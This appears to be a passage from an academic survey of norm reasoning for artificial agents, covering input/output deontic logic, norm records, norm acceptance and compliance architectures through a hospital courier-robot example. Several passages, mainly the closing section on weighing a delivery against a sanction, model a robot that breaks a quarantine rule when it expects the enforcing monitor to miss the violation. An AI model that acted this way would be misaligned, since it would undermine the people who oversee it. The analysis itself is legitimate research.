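- (¬*e*, ¬*d*): if you stay out, do not disinfect.
- (*e*, *d*): if you enter, disinfect.

Suppose the robot enters, so that *A* = {*e*}. The consequences of *e* include *e* and the trivial truth ⊤, but not ¬*e*. The norms (⊤, ¬*e*) and (*e*, *d*) therefore apply, and the output is Cn({¬*e*, *d*}). The robot ought to stay out and ought to disinfect, which is the pragmatic oddity again, but not a contradiction. The output does not contain *e* because input/output logic does not copy the facts into the obligations. For the same reason, it can use factual detachment freely, unlike the ranking semantics.

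Simple-minded output leaves out some conclusions that an agent may need. Suppose Ward 9 has a "closed" sign, and the robot knows that wards close only for quarantine or for fumigation. One norm forbids entry during quarantine, and another forbids it during fumigation. Neither condition follows from the facts, so simple-minded output contains nothing about Ward 9. Makinson and van der Torre's "basic" output adds reasoning by cases, which derives (*a* ∨ *b*, *x*) from (*a*, *x*) and (*b*, *x*), so the robot can conclude that it ought to stay out.

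Reusable output, out₃, feeds its results back in as further input until nothing new appears. Its characteristic rule derives (*a*, *y*) from (*a*, *x*) and (*a* ∧ *x*, *y*). Before the robot has done anything, simple-minded output yields only the obligation to stay out. Under reusable output, staying out is then used as input as if it were a fact, so (¬*e*, ¬*d*) applies and the robot also ought not to disinfect.

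Reuse assumes that agents will do what they ought to do. That is reasonable when a robot plans its own conduct, but not when the duty belongs to another agent. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example that David Makinson took from Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1000, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. Under reusable output, Peter owes the receipt before John has paid. In the hospital, suppose a nurse ought to take the box at the ward door, and the courier ought to record the delivery if the nurse takes it. A courier that reused the nurse's duty as a fact would record the delivery while the box was still in its tray. Pigozzi and van der Torre assign each proposition to the agent who controls it and let an agent reuse only its own duties, so other agents' actions must be supplied as facts.

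### The consistency constraint

Reusable output breaks down when the robot enters the ward:

1. The norm (⊤, ¬*e*) applies in all circumstances, so ¬*e* is in the output.
2. Reuse puts ¬*e* into the input beside the fact *e*. This triggers (¬*e*, ¬*d*), so ¬*d* is in the output.
3. The fact *e* triggers (*e*, *d*), so *d* is in the output.
4. Everything follows from *d* and ¬*d*, so everything is obligatory.

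In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint that prevents this. Before computing the output, the agent removes just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. More exactly, it finds every subset *N*′ of *N* for which out(*N*′, *A*) is consistent with *A* and adding back any other norm from *N* would destroy that consistency. They call the set of these subsets the maxfamily and the set of their outputs the outfamily.

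When the courier is inside the ward, any subset that contains (⊤, ¬*e*) outputs ¬*e*, which contradicts the fact *e*, so no member of the maxfamily can include that norm. The other two can both stay, because *e* triggers (*e*, *d*) and nothing triggers (¬*e*, ¬*d*). The maxfamily therefore has a single member, {(¬*e*, ¬*d*), (*e*, *d*)}, and the output is Cn({*d*}), which means the robot ought to disinfect.

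| Facts | Simple-minded output | Reusable output | Reusable output with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Stay out | Stay out, do not disinfect | Stay out, do not disinfect |
| The robot stays out | Stay out, do not disinfect | Stay out, do not disinfect | Stay out, do not disinfect |
| The robot enters | Stay out, disinfect | Everything | Disinfect |

Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, do the same calculation for Chisholm's own story and show that the method also handles repeated violations. For example, the hospital might add a norm that a robot ought to call a technician if it enters and does not disinfect. When a robot enters and does not disinfect, the constraint removes the norms the robot has already broken, and the output is that it ought to call the technician.

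The constraint removes a norm from the calculation without repealing it. Steen (2025) notes in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* that obligations the agent has violated may still be in force even though they are missing from the output. The robot can use the constrained output to decide what to do next, but the output doesn't show the robot's violation, so whoever imposes the sanction has to go back to the full list of norms.

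*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) attributes the demand for consistency with the facts to Bengt Hansson's view that the input is settled. Nobody can undo what has occurred, and what an agent ought to do must be something it can do. This reasoning fits if *e* means that the robot has entered, but if *e* means that the robot is inside, the robot can still leave and needs an order to be outside. Makinson and van der Torre raise this doubt themselves and suggest that one should perhaps cut the norms only when the input is unalterable. The formalism does not distinguish alterable from unalterable inputs, so the programmer has to choose the input with care.

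Makinson and van der Torre also worry that the result depends on how the norms are worded. Their example concerns a cottage with a fence and a dog, but the same problem can arise for the courier robot. Suppose a single hospital norm, (⊤, ¬(*e* ∨ *b*)), forbids the robot to enter the ward (*e*) or to block its door (*b*). Once the robot has entered, the constraint drops the whole norm, including the ban on blocking. Splitting the norm into (⊤, ¬*e*) and (⊤, ¬*b*) preserves that ban. But suppose another norm requires a robot that has entered to block the door, so that others stay out, and to switch on a warning light. With the unsplit ban, the robot inside gets one clear instruction, to block the door and switch on the light. With the split ban, it gets two incompatible instructions. Makinson and van der Torre say that splitting norms automatically "looks suspiciously like hacking", and they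 leave open whether any purely formal solution exists.

### Conflicting orders

The constraint also handles a conflict that the robot did not cause. Suppose the pharmacy's order is (⊤, *e*) and infection control's is (⊤, ¬*e*). No consistent subset contains both, so the maxfamily has two members, one for each order, and the agent needs a policy for combining their outputs. It can be credulous and accept whatever is in either output, or sceptical and accept only what is in both.

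The sceptical courier has no duty to enter and none to stay out, but it keeps its unrelated duties and can still reason with them. If it ought to hand the box to a nurse, and ought to collect a signature if it hands the box over, then under reusable output it ought to collect the signature. Chellas's minimal logic avoided deontic explosion but lost this inference. Parent and van der Torre credit Lou Goble with three requirements for any logic of conflicting norms: conflicts must be consistent, they must not make everything obligatory, and the logic must not lose too many ordinary inferences. They argue that constrained input/output logic meets all three.

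The sceptical courier robot still has no instruction about the door. If the hospital ranks its norms by strength, the robot can compare the members of the maxfamily and keep the best. One set is at least as good as another if, for each norm found only in the second, some norm found only in the first is at least as strong. If the infection-control norm outranks the pharmacy norm, the robot stays out.

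Because the method ranks whole sets, a weak norm can sometimes defeat a stronger one. Parent and van der Torre give a medical example with three norms. The weakest is not to give chemotherapy, a stronger one is to give it when the patient's test results call for it, and the strongest is that anyone who receives it must have a high enough white blood cell count. If the test results call for chemotherapy but the count is low and nobody can raise it, giving the treatment would violate the strongest norm, so the weakest one prevails and the doctors wait. This seems the right answer, and comparing only the two norms about whether to treat would miss it.

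### The norm record

A pair leaves out much that a courier needs to know, such as whom the norm addresses, when it lapses and what happens to violators. Agent architectures therefore usually store a norm as a record with more fields. Criado, Argente and colleagues use seven fields in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*. Their "condition" field holds the action or goal that the norm controls, which is called the content here.

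The table shows the quarantine norm in this form, where *W* stands for any ward, and the norm instance that results when the hospital closes Ward 7.

| Field | General norm | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic type | F (prohibition) | F |
| Content | enter(*W*) | enter(ward7) |
| Target | the role courier | this robot |
| Activation condition | quarantined(*W*) | quarantined(ward7) |
| Expiration condition | reopened(*W*) | reopened(ward7) |
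| Sanction | one day out of service | one day out of service |
| Reward | none | none |

The general norm in the robot's norm base does not by itself forbid any particular action. On the morning of the quarantine, the robot comes to believe quarantined(ward7), which matches the activation condition if *W* is Ward 7. It also believes that it plays the role of courier. The architecture then substitutes ward7 for *W* throughout the norm, replaces the role with the agent's name, and adds the resulting instance to a separate store. Criado and colleagues require every variable in the record to occur in the activation condition, so this match gives every variable a value. If the sanction included a variable for an officer that did not occur in the activation condition, the instance would not specify who would punish the robot.

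One norm can have many instances. If Ward 9 closes too, the robot creates a second instance. It can also create instances for other couriers, which lets it predict where they will not go and notice when one breaks the rule.

The instance lasts until the robot believes reopened(ward7). The architecture then stops considering the instance, but the general norm stays in the norm base for the next quarantine. In Criado and colleagues' example, a norm obliges firefighters to abandon a rescue once it becomes too risky. The norm expires when the fire is out, so the obligation continues even if the danger eases for a moment. An input/output pair keeps no record that a norm was activated, since the agent works out the output afresh from whatever facts it has. If the courier used pairs, it would consider itself free to enter as soon as "Ward 7 is under quarantine" dropped out of its list of facts,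 perhaps because a message had timed out. A courier using records would stay out, but it would do so indefinitely if nobody told it that the ward had reopened.

The robot's beliefs, rather than the facts, therefore determine when a norm instance begins and ends. Criado and colleagues allow for this by giving the beliefs degrees of certainty, whereas earlier designs with activation and expiration conditions treated them as certain.

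### Permission by default

The deontic type in these records is either obligation or prohibition. Permission is not included because Criado and colleagues assume a "closed legal system", in which an agent may do anything that no norm forbids. This keeps the norm base short, since the hospital has to list only the places a courier must avoid, not the corridors it may use.

Input/output logic defines the same default precisely. An act *x* is negatively permitted in circumstances *a* if ¬*x* is not in the output for *a*. The agent can lose such a permission when it learns more, because new information can add ¬*x* to the output. The agent also can't tell from the permission alone whether the rules don't forbid the act or it is missing information. A courier robot that missed the message about Ward 7 finds no instance forbidding entry and concludes that it may go in, which is correct given the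 norms and facts in its memory but wrong given those that actually hold in the hospital.

Some permissions, such as a signed waiver, are more than the absence of a prohibition. Makinson and van der Torre define two kinds of these positive permissions. The first helps a robot courier check whether a waiver covers what it is about to do. The courier treats the waiver as if it were an obligation, adds it to the norms, and works out what follows. It may add only one permission at a time, because permission to charge at either of two bays is not permission to occupy both. The second helps the infection-control office check whether a new rule would take away something the hospital has expressly allowed. If couriers have permission to bring blood samples out of a ward, and a ban on passing the ward door would force the hospital to forbid that, the office cannot coherently add the ban.

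The seven-field record cannot store either kind directly. Criado and colleagues mention permission norms as a way to make exceptions but leave them out. A programmer can write a single waiver into the activation condition, as in "quarantined and no waiver", but must edit the norm again for each new kind of exception.

### Computation and guarantees

If the activation conditions in the records are simple facts, an agent can check even hundreds of norms quickly by comparing each condition with its list of beliefs.

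Input/output logic takes more computation. Steen reports that deciding whether a given obligation is in the unconstrained output is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same class as deciding whether one formula of propositional logic follows from others. Adding the constraint moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, because the agent must search among subsets of norms and check each candidate for consistency. The number of subsets grows from eight for three norms to more than a billion for thirty. Some programs avoid trying them all in many cases, but no known method does so in every case.

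Steen's program *rio* turns the task into a series of satisfiability problems, for which fast general solvers exist. It computes a finite list from which all the agent's present obligations follow. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs such a list because it would otherwise have to guess its likely obligations and test them one by one, and might miss an important one. *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (Farjami and Pasetto, 2026) encodes the constrained version in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so that a computer can check the reasoning. Its examples include Chisholm's puzzle.

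The extra computation makes it possible to guarantee properties of the norms as a whole. Before deploying robots, a hospital would want to know whether its rules could ever give one of them incompatible orders. Norms have no truth values, so one can't test their consistency directly, but one can test their output. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss several ways to do this. For example, one norm might oblige a courier to enter a ward if a delivery is urgent, while another forbids entry if the ward is under quarantine. Testing each norm's condition separately would miss the conflict, which arises only when both conditions hold. Testing every consistent combination of conditions would find it.

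The records alone do not provide such a test. Criado and colleagues set aside incompatibilities between norms for simplicity. Their agent can therefore hold one instance that obliges it to enter Ward 7 and another that forbids it, and no rule of the architecture derives a conflict from the two. In *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) surveyed tools for building normative systems. They found that one architecture, MOISE+, is not based on a logical or mathematical formalism, and concluded that formal methods could not establish the properties of systems specified in it. Another, INSTAL, translates its norms into a logic program that a designer can query and verify.

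A designer who prefers records can do something similar by turning each one back into a pair. For the quarantine norm, the condition would be that the robot is a courier and the ward has closed and not yet reopened, and the content would be that the robot does not enter. The sanction becomes a separate norm for whoever enforces the rule. The hospital can then run the slow test for conflicts in the office and leave the robots to match records as they work. It has to repeat the test whenever somebody changes a norm.

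## How an agent recognises and accepts a norm

The pairs and records described so far work only if the robot's norm base already contains the right norms. A hospital network carries requests, advice and jokes as well as rules, so the robot must pick out the norms and then decide whether each one should affect its goals. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's 1998 model has rules for both steps. When a message passes certain checks, the agent forms a normative belief, the belief that a norm exists and binds agents of some kind. If the agent also has a reason to accept the norm, it forms a normative goal from that belief.

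### From a message to a normative belief

The agent first checks whether the candidate norm follows from a norm it already recognises. Suppose the courier robot has the standing quarantine rule in its norm base and believes that Ward 7 is under quarantine. The message "Couriers must keep out of Ward 7" is then an instance of that rule, and the robot can believe it regardless of who sent it. An agent with norm records can run this check using the same matching process that creates norm instances.

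If the candidate norm does not follow from any norm the agent already recognises, the agent checks whether the issuer has authority over the norm's content, context and audience. For example, a ward manager may decide who enters the ward but not when the pharmacy opens. The manager has this authority while on duty, but perhaps not after handing over to a deputy. It covers the staff and robots that serve the ward, but not those of another hospital.

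An issuer can abuse their authority, so the agent also considers the issuer's motive. If the agent believes that the order serves the issuer's private interest rather than the interests the issuer's position exists to protect, it does not take the order as a norm. For example, when the ward manager tells couriers to fetch the manager's dry cleaning, the robot may treat this as a request for a favour.

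Suppose the message about Ward 7 arrives at nine o'clock, before the infection-control office has announced the quarantine. The same wording could come from the ward manager or from a visitor's phone.

| Check | Ward manager | Visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from a recognised norm? | No, the robot knows of no quarantine | No, the robot knows of no quarantine |
| Does the issuer have authority over this content? | Yes, access to the ward | No |
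| Is the context right? | Yes, the manager is on duty | Not reached |
| Does the issuer have authority over this audience? | Yes, couriers that serve the ward | Not reached |
| Is the motive acceptable? | Yes, as far as the robot can tell | Not reached |
| Result | Normative belief | No normative belief |

The robot can still use the visitor's message. It can believe that the visitor wants couriers to stay away, keep out as a favour, or ask infection control whether something has happened. When the office announces the quarantine at half past nine, the prohibition follows from the standing rule, and the robot comes to believe that the prohibition holds, which it would not believe on the visitor's orders. If the visitor had said "the hospital has closed Ward 7", that would have been a report of a norm, and the robot would have needed to judge the visitor's reliability instead of their authority.

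A normative belief concerns a class of agents. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, gives it roughly this form, where *x* is the agent, *y* the issuer and *C* the class:

BEL*x*(GOAL*y*(every *z* in *C* does *a*)).

The norm concerns *x* only if *x* also believes that it belongs to *C*. The courier can therefore form a normative belief from a rule for porters without having to do anything. But if the courier adopts the general goal that every member of the class should do *a*, it also has an interest in what the others do. Castelfranchi observes that such an agent is disappointed, not just surprised, when others fail to conform. This helps explain why an agent that accepts a norm might also issue it again and monitor others.

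### Judging authority and motive

The 1998 model specifies what the agent should check but not how to compute the answers. It has no procedure for working out how far an issuer's powers extend, or for inferring a motive from an order.

Authority is the easier of the two. Castelfranchi notes that human institutions signal it with uniforms, role symbols and official documents. A hospital could sign its messages digitally, but a signature only shows who sent a message, and the robot also needs to know what the sender may regulate. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, defines authorities as the agents that the system's norms assign to make norms, punish violations or reward compliance. An agent can therefore look up who has authority, but only if it already knows those norms, so the robot's designer must supply some norms or authorities at the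 start.

Their formal rule for adopting a norm checks that the issuer is one of these authorities, but not that the norm falls within the issuer's powers. This seems too permissive. A technician whose only official power is to take offending robots out of service would count as an authority, so if the technician issued a rule about storing drugs, the courier would treat it as properly issued. The content check in the 1998 model would prevent this, but only if someone could specify how to carry it out.

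López y López and colleagues do not have agents check whether a norm's issuer is pursuing a personal interest, because agents can't easily tell and because the check is too restrictive for many groups. They give the example of a businessman who founds a company to make a profit and issues most of its norms for that purpose. His employees still adopt the norms for as long as they want to keep their jobs, so the motive for adopting a norm can differ from the motive for issuing it.

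A defender of the 1998 model could answer that making a profit is a proper purpose for the head of a company, so rules that serve it would pass the check, while an order to wash the owner's car would fail. This resolves the example, but it makes the check even harder to apply, because the agent now has to know the proper purpose of every position.

There is still a reason to want a check of this kind. Castelfranchi argues that norms must be impersonal on both sides, so that the issuer does not speak in a private capacity and the addressee is just one member of a class. *The Mental Path of Norms* (Conte and Castelfranchi 2006) likewise bases its account of norms and conventions on impersonal commands. An order that expresses only the issuer's own wishes is not impersonal, even if everybody obeys it.

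But Castelfranchi also gives reasons to doubt that agents could apply the check. A child brushes its teeth because its mother insists, without knowing anything about decay. Citizens often obey their government in the same way, and their ignorance allows norms that serve one class or the legislators themselves. An agent that doesn't know what a norm is for will rarely notice that the issuer is abusing it. A courier robot would probably have to presume that the issuer's motive is good and reject a norm only when the abuse is flagrant.

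### From a normative belief to a normative goal

Recognising a norm does not give the agent a reason to do anything about it. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, complain that much research on agent societies assumed that agents would adopt new norms and obey the authorities, without explaining why they would be willing to. The 1998 model has an explanation. The agent forms a normative goal only if it believes that the norm exists and that fulfilling the norm serves a goal it already has. In simplified symbols, with *q* for what the norm requires and *p* for the existing goal:

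BEL(there is a norm that *q*) ∧ BEL(fulfilling the norm serves *p*) ∧ GOAL(*p*) → NGOAL(*q*).

Let *q* be staying out of Ward 7 and *p* be remaining in service. The robot believes that the prohibition exists and that violating it would put the robot out of service for a day. It wants to remain in service, so it adopts staying out of the ward as a normative goal. It decides later whether this goal or the delivery takes priority.

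Now suppose that the hospital will scrap the robot that evening, and the robot has no other goal that obedience would serve. It recognises the prohibition but does not accept it. The norm still applies to the robot, because acceptance changes an agent's goals, not the norm's validity. As Castelfranchi puts it, we can refuse to do what a norm prescribes, but we cannot cancel the duty.

Goals acquired in this way are conditional. Castelfranchi defines goal adoption in general as coming to have a goal because one believes somebody else has it, and keeping it only while one believes this. A normative goal similarly depends on the beliefs and the prior goal that support it. If the hospital announces that it will no longer punish violations, the courier can lose its reason for accepting the rule even though it still believes the rule is in force.

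Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum distinguish acceptance from internalisation, in which the content of the norm itself serves the agent's goal:

BEL(*q* serves *p*) ∧ GOAL(*p*) → GOAL(*q*).

This formula does not mention a norm. Suppose a second courier robot has the goal of keeping its air filter clean, and the filter clogs in infected wards. Staying out of Ward 7 serves that goal whether or not a rule requires it. The two robots behave alike as long as the rule and the filter stay the same. If the hospital repeals the rule, only the second robot still has a reason to stay out. It loses that reason if a technician fits it with a better filter, even though the rule remains in force.

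An agent can also pick up a norm by imitation. A third courier notices that the other robots pass Ward 7 without stopping, and does the same. It need not believe that a norm exists or have a view about what obedience achieves. Castelfranchi distinguishes imitation, in which the agent thinks "me too", from goal adoption, in which one agent does something for another. Imitation needs very little reasoning, but the imitator can't tell a rule from a coincidence, such as the other couriers having no deliveries for Ward 7 that day. The imitator will also copy bad behaviour. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, gave people strong incentives to break a rule and found that examples of violations triggered further violations.

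Under the 1998 rule, the agent looks for a reason to accept each norm separately. López y López and colleagues instead tie acceptance to membership of a society. An agent adopts a new norm if it is one of the norm's addressees, it has not already adopted the norm, a recognised authority issued the norm, and the agent has a reason to stay in the society. The main reason to stay is that membership helps goals that are at least as important to the agent as those its duties there hinder. An agent may also stay because it has not yet carried out a norm it decided to comply with, owes somebody a favour, belongs to a group whose members support each other, or is under threat.

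The courier robot would then accept even a pointless rule about which side of the lift to stand on, because working in the hospital is worthwhile overall. This is realistic, and it saves the robot from searching for a benefit in every rule. It also makes acceptance less selective. The robot can refuse a properly issued norm only if it has no reason to remain in the hospital, although it can still decide not to comply with a norm it has adopted.

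### Is acceptance always instrumental?

People often seem to follow norms as ends in themselves, whether or not the content of those norms serves any of their other goals. Researchers also call this internalisation, in a different sense from the 1998 paper's.

Castelfranchi, a co-author of the 1998 model, makes one of the strongest statements of this objection. He distinguishes three reasons for adopting somebody else's goal. Adoption can be instrumental, as when Adam Smith's butcher provides our dinner to earn his own income. It can also be cooperative, when both parties need each other to reach a common goal, or terminal, when it serves no further goal of the adopter's own. Castelfranchi argues that norm adoption is ideally terminal and that obeying merely to avoid a sanction is "sub-ideal".

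The argument is that norms prescribe an attitude as well as an act. Suppose a pregnant woman on a bus claims a seat as her right. If the person sitting there gets up because the bus has reached their stop, or out of pity, out of fear or for two dollars, she has the seat but nobody has acknowledged her right. This matters because she would owe gratitude for a favour but owes nothing for a seat that is hers by right. On this view, a courier that stays out of Ward 7 only to avoid a day out of service performs the act the norm requires, but for the wrong kind of reason.

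Castelfranchi gives a practical reason for a hospital to care about its robots' attitude to the rule as well as whether they keep out. External enforcement depends on somebody watching, but an agent can hardly avoid noticing its own violations. A society whose agents internalise norms therefore needs less surveillance and has fewer violations and sanctions. If the corridor logs fail for a week, a courier that accepted the rule only because of the sanction may stop accepting it, while one that treats obedience as an end has no reason to change.

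*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) provides evidence that people behave in this way, from four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. It explains conformity by four factors: intrinsic respect for rules, external incentives, social expectations and social preferences (concern for how one's acts affect others). In the baseline experiments, 55–70% of participants conformed to an arbitrary rule even though doing so left them worse off and served no obvious ordinary goal.

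The University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) quotes Molleman's conclusion that people act from sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules and from a desire to live up to what they think others expect. The first motive looks terminal. The second fits the 1998 rule easily, with *p* as the goal of meeting other people's expectations. Because the 55–70% figure does not separate the two motives, it is strong evidence against the idea that people obey only for material reward, but weaker evidence against instrumental acceptance in general.

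Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum have a direct reply, since they say that their rule is not the only source of normative goals. In that case, the "only if" in their wording describes acceptance by this route and does not exclude others. A designer could add a second rule that turns every normative belief straight into a normative goal:

BEL(there is a norm that *q*) → NGOAL(*q*).

An agent with this rule would follow norms as ends in themselves, but it could not recognise a norm and decline to accept it. It could still decide that a message is not a norm, or violate a norm after accepting it.

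Another reply keeps the original rule and lets *p* be the goal of respecting legitimate norms. Fulfilling the quarantine rule serves that goal, so even the most dutiful courier accepts the rule instrumentally. But this would make the claim that acceptance is instrumental nearly empty, because one could describe anyone who follows any norm in the same way. The claim has content only if *p* is a goal that does not refer to norms, and in that form it is probably false of people.

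The designer of an artificial agent decides how it comes to accept norms. Giving the courier robot a goal of respecting legitimate norms has an advantage over the automatic rule, because the robot can weigh that goal against others. The designer could also let the robot learn to obey by default. It would first calculate the costs and benefits of each norm. If the answer stayed the same and the norm remained prominent among the other robots, it would stop calculating and simply obey. It would need to resume calculating if the norm fell out of use. Castelfranchi describes similar behaviour in drivers, who stop at a red light without thinking but can think about the rule when an ambulance behind them needs to get through.

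### Acceptance by coherence with other attitudes

Joseph, Sierra and colleagues (2009) object in *Deductive coherence and norm adoption* that the 1998 paper recognises the importance of acceptance but does not explain how it works. They argue that to accept a norm, an agent has to work out what the norm implies for everything else it believes and wants. Their mechanism uses the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, in which people accept or reject a piece of information according to how well it fits with the rest.

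The agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and norms become the nodes of a graph. A link between two nodes has a weight between −1 and 1, positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. Joseph and colleagues derive the weights from logical deduction. If one statement implies another by itself, the link has weight 1. If the implication needs one further premise, the weight is ½, and more premises reduce it further. If two statements directly contradict each other, their link has weight −1. The less certain the agent is of the statements, the more the weights shrink.

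The agent then divides the nodes into an accepted set and a rejected set. A division satisfies a positive link if both nodes are in the same set, and a negative link if they are in different sets. Its strength is

(sum of the sizes of the satisfied links' weights) / (number of links in the graph),

and the agent looks for the strongest division. It accepts a norm if the norm is in the accepted set.

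Take a courier robot with four nodes and three links, and weights chosen for illustration:

- The norm of staying out of Ward 7 supports the goal of preventing infection (0.6).
- The norm conflicts with the goal of delivering the box to the bedside (−0.5).
- The delivery goal and the belief that the patient needs the medicine today support each other (0.4).

If the robot accepts the norm and the infection goal and rejects the other two nodes, it satisfies all three links, and the strength is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5. But accepting the delivery goal and the belief while rejecting the norm and the infection goal satisfies the same links and has the same strength. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes which links are satisfied, so every choice has an opposite of equal strength. Joseph and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria, such as preferring the set whose members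 cohere better among themselves. That criterion favours the norm here, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the link between the patient's need and the delivery were 0.7, the robot would reject the norm.

The example also shows a danger, because the robot that accepts the norm can reach the maximum strength only by rejecting the belief that the patient needs the medicine. Keeping that belief would leave a link unsatisfied and reduce the strength to about 0.37. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may discard beliefs that contradict its decision, and compare this to the way people justify their choices afterwards. They reply that fundamental beliefs will nearly always survive because most of the agent's other attitudes support them. This support protects general beliefs about how the hospital works better than it protects an isolated fact about one patient, so a designer would want to fix such facts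 in the accepted set.

The paper's case study follows one state's reasoning about a water-sharing treaty between southern Indian states. In 1891, before the treaty, the state's attitudes have a coherence of 0.32. In 1892 it considers an obligation to release 300 billion cubic feet of water a year to its neighbour, which threatens to attack if it refuses. Adding the obligation and the related beliefs lowers the coherence to 0.225, but the state accepts the norm. By 1991 economic growth has raised the state's water use. Its belief that it cannot meet its own demand now conflicts with its other attitudes, the obligation falls into the rejected set, and the state breaks the treaty.

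The state accepts the norm even though it makes the state's attitudes less coherent, because the method compares ways of dividing the present graph, not the graph before and after the norm arrived. In 1892 no two nodes conflicted, so the state could accept everything. This makes it unclear what the threat of attack contributed to the decision, though it might have been decisive in a real negotiation. The case is a worked illustration whose weights are derived from degrees of belief that the modellers chose, and they left experimental evaluation for later.

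Compared with the 1998 rule, the coherence method takes account of a norm's conflicts as well as its benefits, and it can reverse an acceptance when circumstances change. It also makes acceptance harder to distinguish from compliance. In the 1998 model, the courier can hold both staying out and delivering as goals and choose between them at the door. A coherence-maximising courier tends to reject one of these goals earlier, so if it goes in, it has usually stopped accepting the norm.

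Finding the strongest division is NP-complete, though Joseph and colleagues report that approximate methods give good results. They also let agents differ in temperament, so one mildly disturbed by a small loss of coherence may ignore it, while a more disturbed one may reject the norm and campaign to change it. *Coherence-Driven Argumentation to Norm Consensus*, by Joseph and Prakken, develops this last possibility in a model of two coherence-based agents that deliberate about how to regulate an activity. A courier that found the quarantine rule incoherent with its deliveries could then propose an exception for urgent medicine before reaching the ward door.

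## How an agent decides whether to comply

When the courier robot reaches Ward 7, it may have to choose between its goal of staying out and its goal of delivering the box to the bedside. Whether it obeys the norm and stays out can depend on its decision procedure. Some procedures always put the norm first. Others use a fixed ranking, compare the loss from obeying with the loss from a sanction, or score complete plans.

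### Agents that obey whenever they can

In *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco calls an agent norm-oriented if its main purpose is to fulfil norms, and goal-oriented if it mainly pursues its own goals while trying to fulfil norms. Agents built on NoA, an architecture Martin Kollingbaum presented in 2005, are norm-oriented. A NoA agent has no goals of its own. It acts to fulfil its obligations, and prohibitions restrict how it may do so. It tracks which norms are active, looks for plans that would fulfil its obligations, and labels the forbidden actions in those plans. It keeps these actions available because it may need one of them if its norms conflict.

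If the pharmacy's order to deliver to the bedside conflicts with infection control's ban on entry, every plan that fulfils the order includes a forbidden action, so the robot has to violate one of the two norms. Much of Kollingbaum's work is about detecting and resolving such conflicts. If the norms don't conflict, the robot obeys them. If the delivery is merely desirable and nobody has ordered it, a NoA robot has nothing to weigh against the prohibition.

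Writers disagree about whether such an agent is norm-autonomous. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, says it is, because it can deliberately violate a norm when norms conflict. Criado Pacheco says Kollingbaum's work does not cover autonomous decisions about compliance. The 1998 criteria support Criado Pacheco's view, since they require an agent that can violate a norm to pursue its own goals.

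Normative KGP (knowledge, goals and plans) agents have goals of their own. Their norms belong to roles, so a robot acting as a courier takes on the norms for couriers. If a goal conflicts with a norm, the agent always follows the norm. A KGP courier forbidden to enter Ward 7 would stay out, but its delivery goal could still lead it to look for a permitted alternative, such as handing the box to a nurse at the door. Criado Pacheco notes that the design gives agents no way to decide which of two conflicting norms to obey.

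### Fixed orderings in BOID

Jan Broersen and colleagues published the BOID architecture in 2001, naming it after its four components, beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules for drawing conclusions from what the agent has observed or already concluded. The designer ranks the components in advance. The agent applies the rules of the highest-ranked component first and skips any rule whose conclusion would contradict what it has already concluded.

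Suppose the courier robot has observed that Ward 7 is under quarantine, and has one rule in each component:

- Belief: delivering to the bedside requires entering the ward.
- Obligation: if the ward is under quarantine, stay out.
- Intention: enter the ward with the box, as planned before the quarantine.
- Desire: deliver the box to the bedside.

| Step | Order B-O-I-D | Order B-I-O-D |
|---|---|---|
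| 1 | Accept the belief | Accept the belief |
| 2 | Accept the obligation to stay out | Accept the intention to enter |
| 3 | Skip the intention, which contradicts the obligation | Skip the obligation, which contradicts the intention |
| 4 | Skip the desire, which would require entry | Accept the desire |
| Result | The robot stays out | The robot enters |

Under the second ordering, the robot's behaviour depends on when it made its plan. Suppose another courier with the same ordering receives a box for Ward 7 just after the quarantine begins. It has a desire to deliver the box but no intention yet. Because obligations rank above desires, it stays out. The two robots have the same rules and carry equally urgent medicine, but only the one that planned earlier goes in. If a designer ranked desires above obligations, the robots would enter in both cases.

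Criado Pacheco objects that a BOID agent treats norms the same way in all circumstances, which suits controlled environments with foreseeable situations but not complex ones. But the fixed ranking makes the agent easy to check. If a hospital knows that a robot uses the order B-O-I-D, it can be sure that no desire, however strong, will make the robot enter the ward.

### Weighing the delivery against the sanction

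In *Deliberate Normative Agents*, Boella and Lesmo (2001) describe an agent that decides whether to comply by considering the consequences of obeying and of violating the norm. According to Criado Pacheco, the agent compares what it would lose by fulfilling the norm with what it would lose through the sanction. The enforcer is also an agent, with its own motives and a limited ability to detect and punish violations. An agent may therefore violate a norm because it cannot comply, has a conflicting goal, expects to escape detection, or expects the enforcer to let the violation pass.

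In the hospital, the enforcer could be a program that reads the corridor logs and takes offending robots out of service. Like any monitor, it will miss some entries. It may also leave an offending robot in service if that robot is needed for the afternoon round.

Criado Pacheco complains that the paper does not explain how to model the enforcer or how the utility function uses that model. A minimal version needs only three numbers. Let *v* be the value of the delivery, *s* the cost of the fine (here, the day out of service), and *p* the probability that the enforcer detects the violation and punishes it. If staying out is worth nothing, the expected utility of entering is

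*v* − *ps*.

Suppose the delivery is worth 6 and the fine is 10. Entering is then worth 6 − 10*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, the robot expects to gain 1 by entering, so it enters. If *p* is 0.8, it expects to lose 2, so it stays out.

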